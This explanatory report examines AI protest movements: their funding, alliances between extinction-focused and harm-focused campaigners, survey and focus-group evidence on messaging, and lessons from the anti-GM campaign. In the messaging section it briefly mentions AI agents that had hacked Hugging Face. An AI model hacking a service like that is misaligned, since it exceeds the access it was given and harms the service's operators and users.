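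Weiss-Blatt is right that the wider field has had very large donations. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. PauseAI spent less than a thousandth of that amount in three years. Donors like Buterin could have funded a much bigger protest movement if they had wanted one. They seem to have preferred research and lobbying, and PauseAI's leaders have had to argue at length that protest is worth funding at all.

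The industry has much more to spend on politics than the protesters. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. That is over 160 times what PauseAI had spent by the following summer.

A small budget can still come from very few people. Da Rui and Fournes wanted to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing", which suggests that it has depended heavily on one or two large donors at a time. Such a donor could have a lot of influence over its plans. The French branch's membership fees protect better against this, because no single member can threaten to close the branch.

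Irreplaceable gives critics a stronger case. It was hiring staff in the month it launched, so it must have had substantial money, or expected it, before it had many supporters. The walkout's small crowds could mean that professional organisers acted before they had much public support, or that a new group called a national protest in a hurry.

The charge is weakest against the local campaigns. Residents of places such as Howell Township had their own reasons to object to a nearby data centre, and citizens started most of November's ballot measures.

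No evidence has emerged that anyone paid people to attend the marches, and many marchers gave detailed reasons for coming that no donor would have scripted. But donors can influence which demand the public hears by paying for the stage and the placards. An illustrator who came to object to the theft of her work, for example, may have been photographed as part of a crowd calling for a pause in AI development.

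## Whether concern about present harms and about extinction can share a movement

Campaigners disagree about whether an illustrator who wants to protect her work and a programmer who fears extinction should march together. Some think the people who fear extinction are too few to make progress alone. Others expect a joint campaign to neglect the risk of extinction, or to make the people who fear it look foolish. No AI coalition has lasted long enough to settle the question, so most of the evidence comes from survey experiments and other movements.

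### The case for an alliance

Campaigners who fear extinction are few. Understanding AI reports that American protests about AI safety used to draw about 25 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres in early 2026. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety could never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Such an alliance would join researchers, who can mostly only publish papers, with nurses who can strike and residents who can vote out a councillor.

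John Sherman, the podcaster who lost his job over a remark about burning down the labs, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a developer is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenage son is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would talk to each of them about their own worry first.

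These worries would also bring in politicians whom concern about extinction alone might not. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, worked together on a bill to track jobs lost to AI. In 2024 attorneys general from 44 states endorsed a bill on preventing child exploitation with AI, far broader support than the Sanders–Casar bill on superintelligence has attracted.

The two camps could also want the same law for different reasons. A regulator that had to approve every model before its release could check both whether it was safe for teenagers and whether it could help someone build a weapon. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager, which a coroner partly attributed to harmful online content. Ministers have since extended the act to AI chatbots.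 A law passed because of one visible harm can therefore be broadened, but this one has been broadened to cover more kinds of online service. It would need quite different powers to stop a company from training a dangerous model in private.

Some people go further and argue that the two concerns are really one. Transformer's writer argued that losing control to AI is a natural extension of losing jobs to it and of a few companies gaining too much power. McCoy called job losses and surveillance the "symptoms" and unaccountable billionaires the disease. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that existing AI systems could worsen other existential risks without becoming superintelligent. For instance, a country flooded with fabricated news might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has since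 distinguished a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock.

If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk, someone who fears extinction has a direct reason to care about misinformation and surveillance. But the argument gives a much weaker reason to people who fear a sudden takeover, as most of the speakers in San Francisco seemed to. It also relies on two meanings of "control". Pull the Plug wants the public to control the companies, and PauseAI wants people to be able to control the machines.

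### The case against

Anton Leicht, a commentator who doubts that popular demands make good policy, thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and fears that a clumsy mass movement could ruin both. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* he predicted that such a movement would "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will listen to whoever has organised. Transformer's writer added that the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so the issue may need a coalition to get on the agenda at all. This is a good answer to the fear that allies will push extinction off the agenda, though it doesn't address the fear that they will ask for the wrong things.

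Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, had that second fear. He expected an alliance to be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, and gave data centres' water use as an example. He has a point, because water use is a weak complaint in most places. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks that technical people underestimate what the public can understand, and that some are "very rude and dismissive" about involving it. A campaign could check its own leaflets for errors, but PauseAI would find it harder to correct a partner's leaflets without seeming to confirm Rogers's criticism.

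Many people on the harm-focused side don't believe in the danger of extinction at all. The journalist Brian Merchant, who writes about workers and AI, told Understanding AI that Bernie Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some of them think the companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. People can march together without resolving this disagreement. It matters more when the coalition has to decide what to give up in a negotiation, because each side will think the other's main demand is the obvious one to drop.

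Party politics also makes a shared movement difficult. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, watched climate change become a partisan issue in the United States and wants to avoid the same outcome for AI "at all costs". An alliance with progressive groups makes this harder, and it doesn't guarantee their support, since the two camps have backed rival Democrats. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. Foushee, whose supporters included a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson, narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote the AI safety bill SB 1047, ran for Congress against a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

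Opponents can also try to satisfy only one coalition partner. The White House's proposed AI framework of March 2026 begins with measures to protect children, but it would also override state laws that limit AI development. A child safety group might reasonably accept that bargain, but it would be a serious defeat for anyone who hoped California would restrain frontier models.

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, criticises these alliances from outside. In his open letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. Ng wants faster AI development and treats a loose collection of groups as a single "anti-AI coalition", but Sherman's side roads do leave campaigners open to his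 charge. They can easily answer it if they talk about children because they are worried about children, and not just to get people to a meeting about superintelligence.

### Testing whether the concerns compete

In 2023, the editors of the journal Nature were among the critics who complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They urged everyone to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues that it should take relatively little evidence to justify discussing an enormous possible harm. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether discussing extinction draws attention away from present harms.

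Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about existential risk makes people less concerned about the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

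Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

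In the first experiment, the warnings raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was almost the same in the third. The table shows how the same warnings affected concern about immediate harms. The figures in brackets are P values, which Hoes and Gilardi adjusted because they were testing dozens of hypotheses and some would have looked true by chance. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

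| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only result that supports the critics comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not appear again in the third experiment, which was larger. Judging by the third experiment's unadjusted P value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing, and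 more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs. But the participants read them once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. The experiments also measured opinions, not competition for limited resources such as money and the time of experts and ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

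The evidence about institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the distraction argument "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while people were also discussing extinction. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on catastrophic risks, but climate summits similarly focus more on global warming than on local air pollution. However, attention to present harms could have grown faster if governments had not also been thinking about extinction, and this can't be tested directly.

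The two camps compete for donations and for time on stage. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) puts civil society's share of the world's AI funding at less than 0.1 percent. With so little money available, a grant to one group can easily mean a rejection for another, but both would gain much more from raising the total than from winning a larger share of it.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Leicht worries about the reverse. He thinks popular complaints about present harms will crowd extinction out of legislation. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on newspaper readers provides little evidence about that, because a bill's sponsors decide what to trade away and may never ask the public.

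### What alarms people and what makes them act

In a trial reported in March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, to find out which worries could bring people into a movement. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network, the harm that caused the most concern was AI-enabled warfare, meaning weapons such as drones and robots that operate without meaningful human oversight.

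The researchers also measured willingness to act, and the order was different. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on their index. Environmental harm scored highest at 100, while job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are probably relative to the highest one. If so, 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act.

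Environmental harm ranked highest on the index, so the index doesn't support the Contentious Politics of AI Network's inference that warfare, as the most alarming issue, was also the most likely to cause protest. One likely reason is that people can protest against a proposed data centre at its site or at a planning meeting, but have no obvious place to protest against an autonomous weapon. The same is true of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate the speed of exponential change, and find it hard to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children moved them most and existential risk least.

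Warnings about extinction may be received better when they follow a discussion of present harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which the consultancy recorded people's reactions to messages as they heard them. The most effective message began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, and finally to future catastrophes. It worked with conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups are small and these only tested messages, so the result shows that people will listen to the whole message, but not that they will act on it.

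In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects, Social Change Lab warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may not "translate to real-world mobilization". More than a quarter of its study participants did sign a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the petition was already on the screen in front of them. Marching takes much more effort, and most of the sympathisers in the Dutch missile study did not march.

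An average can also hide the people who matter most to a small movement. The risk of extinction might leave 95 people in a hundred unmoved and persuade the other five to give up their jobs. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days because of it. In autumn 2026 PauseAI drew several hundred people to a march almost entirely about extinction, while Pull the Plug, which talked about the environment and jobs, drew "hundreds" to its own. Extinction was the worst-scoring message in the survey, but it drew roughly as many people as some of the better-scoring ones, though the September warnings had probably changed how people felt about it by then.

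*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the 300 people at the February march in London with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that helped stop a data centre in Pennsylvania. It would be fairer to compare two marches or two petitions, and tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign in September.

### What helps coalitions last

In a 2017 review, sociologists Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos found that social movement coalitions form more easily when the groups already know each other, have compatible ideas and enough resources, and face a threat or opportunity that gives them reason to cooperate. In an earlier study of protest at American colleges between 1930 and 1990, Van Dyke found that threats to several groups at once tended to bring different movements together, while narrower local threats mostly united groups within a single movement.

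The September warnings were a threat of the broader kind, and the walkout's list of partners grew quickly afterwards. Once people stop talking about a shared threat, it does less to hold a coalition together. Earlier friendships then matter more, because a group that trusts its partner is less likely to take an awkward speech as a betrayal. Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer found that the founders of Win Without War, an American coalition against the invasion of Iraq, had mostly recruited people they had worked with before.

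People who belong to both sides can do much to link them, since they know what will offend each. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug and Jon Warnow of Humans in Control link AI groups to the climate movement in this way. Fewer people seem to have long records in both extinction-focused and harm-focused AI groups, partly because most of the groups are new. This may have made the partnership between PauseAI and Pull the Plug easier to abandon.

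Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy, who studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, distinguished coalitions that form for one event from those meant to endure. Unions and environmentalists could protest together for a few days with a loose agreement about tactics. To keep working together, they needed to commit money and staff and agree on how to make decisions. By this standard, nearly all the joint AI protests have been the work of event coalitions. PauseAI could barely fund its own central team in 2026, so it had little to contribute to a shared one.

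Groups also have to connect their accounts of what is wrong. One way is frame bridging, a term David Snow and colleagues used in a 1986 paper for linking two compatible but unconnected accounts. Irreplaceable's slogan about careers, backyards, privacy and lives is an example. Another way is frame extension, in which a movement adds other people's concerns to its own to recruit them. Stop the AI Race did this when it invited nurses and artists to its July march.

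Extension is riskier. Robert Benford and Snow noted in a later review that it often starts disputes over purity and territory, as it had in the nuclear disarmament movement. The London marcher who disliked the "generic lefty" speeches was complaining about purity. Bridging would be less likely to produce such complaints, but it requires the two accounts to be compatible, and the claim that AI is overhyped conflicts with the claim that it will soon outthink us.

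Even a large coalition can collapse if its members joined for partisan reasons. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed 5,398 people at American anti-war demonstrations between 2007 and 2009. The biggest protests shrank from hundreds of thousands to thousands and eventually hundreds. Democrats left in especially large numbers after Barack Obama's election, even though American troops were still in Iraq and Obama sent more to Afghanistan. Many had evidently been protesting against a Republican president as much as against the war. The main anti-war coalition lost members and money as they left.

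The walkout's partners face the same danger. Irreplaceable plans to press a new president and Congress to legislate in 2029. If that president is a Democrat, some supporters may trust the administration to handle the problem and stop turning up just when Irreplaceable needs them. Extinction-focused campaigners would have less reason to stop, since a superintelligence would be no safer under a president they liked. They could help keep such a coalition going, if it hadn't already driven them away.

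### Ways of cooperating

Rogers thinks the climate movement can hold together lobbyists, lawyers and people who block roads because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. She told Transformer she wondered whether AI groups could agree on a single goal like that if they met regularly. So far they have cooperated more loosely.

| Way of cooperating | What it gains | What it costs | What would break it |
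|---|---|---|---|
| One demand with many reasons, as in the San Francisco march of July 2026 and the October walkout | A clear message and a larger crowd, without agreement on why | The newcomers' own complaints go unanswered | A partner gets what it wanted elsewhere, or someone has to define a vague demand |
| A list of demands, as in the joint statement after the February march in London | Every group can sign without giving anything up | Ministers can grant the cheapest item and ignore the rest | Two demands conflict, for example if a citizens' assembly rejects a pause |
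| A shared local remedy, such as a moratorium on data centres | A decision that officials can make soon, with support from both parties | It barely slows AI if the developer builds elsewhere | The developer fixes the noise and the bills, or offers another site |
| Parallel marches, as in London in November and December 2026 | Each group keeps its own message and speakers | Smaller crowds, and politicians hear separate demands | One group publicly attacks the other, or they compete for the same donors |

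Michaël Trazzi deliberately chose a single demand for the march in March. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he wrote to Understanding AI. He wanted something that AI companies' leaders and employees could support, and he left out the technical details of a pause, which supporters might have disagreed about. PauseAI US similarly welcomes people with any concern about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions, De Simone said. This rule is sensible for a membership organisation, but it makes an alliance with a union lopsided, because the union's members would support PauseAI's solutions and get nothing specific in return.

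A single demand would be fairer if it addressed several complaints. Compulsory approval before a model's release comes closer to this than a conditional pause, and a data centre moratorium comes closer still for people who live nearby. Merchant doubted that the head of America's largest union federation could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy, so unions may have to settle their own demands before anyone can find a shared one.

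### The campaign against genetically modified crops

In the 1990s, European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food found a demand that suited nearly everyone. GM soya began arriving in Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. Shoppers had come to distrust official assurances about food because of the disease, although it had nothing to do with GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 46 to 65 percent in France.

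Environmentalists feared that GM crops would harm wildlife, consumer groups wanted to know what was in their food, and some religious groups thought scientists were interfering with creation. Many farmers didn't want to depend on Monsanto, the American company that sold much of the seed. In Britain, dozens of organisations joined the Five Year Freeze, a coalition that wanted a five-year halt to growing GM crops, importing GM food and patenting the genes of food crops. They didn't need to agree on which danger was real, because keeping GM crops out of fields and GM food out of shops would deal with all of them.

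Campaigners could also pressure people who had little reason to resist. GM soya offered shoppers no obvious benefit, so a supermarket lost almost nothing by dropping it. The frozen food chain Iceland did so in 1998, and other big British supermarkets followed within about a year. Several national governments then blocked new approvals, and the European Union authorised no new GM products until 2004. The campaigners achieved this without enormous marches, which should encourage AI protesters who have gathered outside OpenAI in groups of about two dozen.

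AI campaigners would find it hard to copy the anti-GM campaign's method. Millions of people use chatbots because they find them useful, and no retailer could withdraw frontier AI the way supermarkets could withdraw GM food. A halt to new models would also leave many complaints about present harms unresolved, whereas a GM ban met almost every objection to the technology.

The anti-GM coalition could also win in one region. By 2018, European Union farmers grew GM crops on little more than 100,000 hectares, while American farmers grew them on about 75 million. A French shopper who didn't want to eat GM food could count that as a success. Local victories matter just as much to campaigners focused on present harms, since a deepfake law protects people in the country that passes it. But a local victory wouldn't satisfy someone who fears extinction if American or Chinese companies kept developing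 advanced AI.

The campaign against GM foods also shows that a coalition can succeed with a poorly supported claim. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Some AI campaigners might be willing to succeed with similarly weak claims about data centres and water. That would be particularly bad for those who fear extinction, because they are asking the public to trust experts about a danger that nobody has yet seen.
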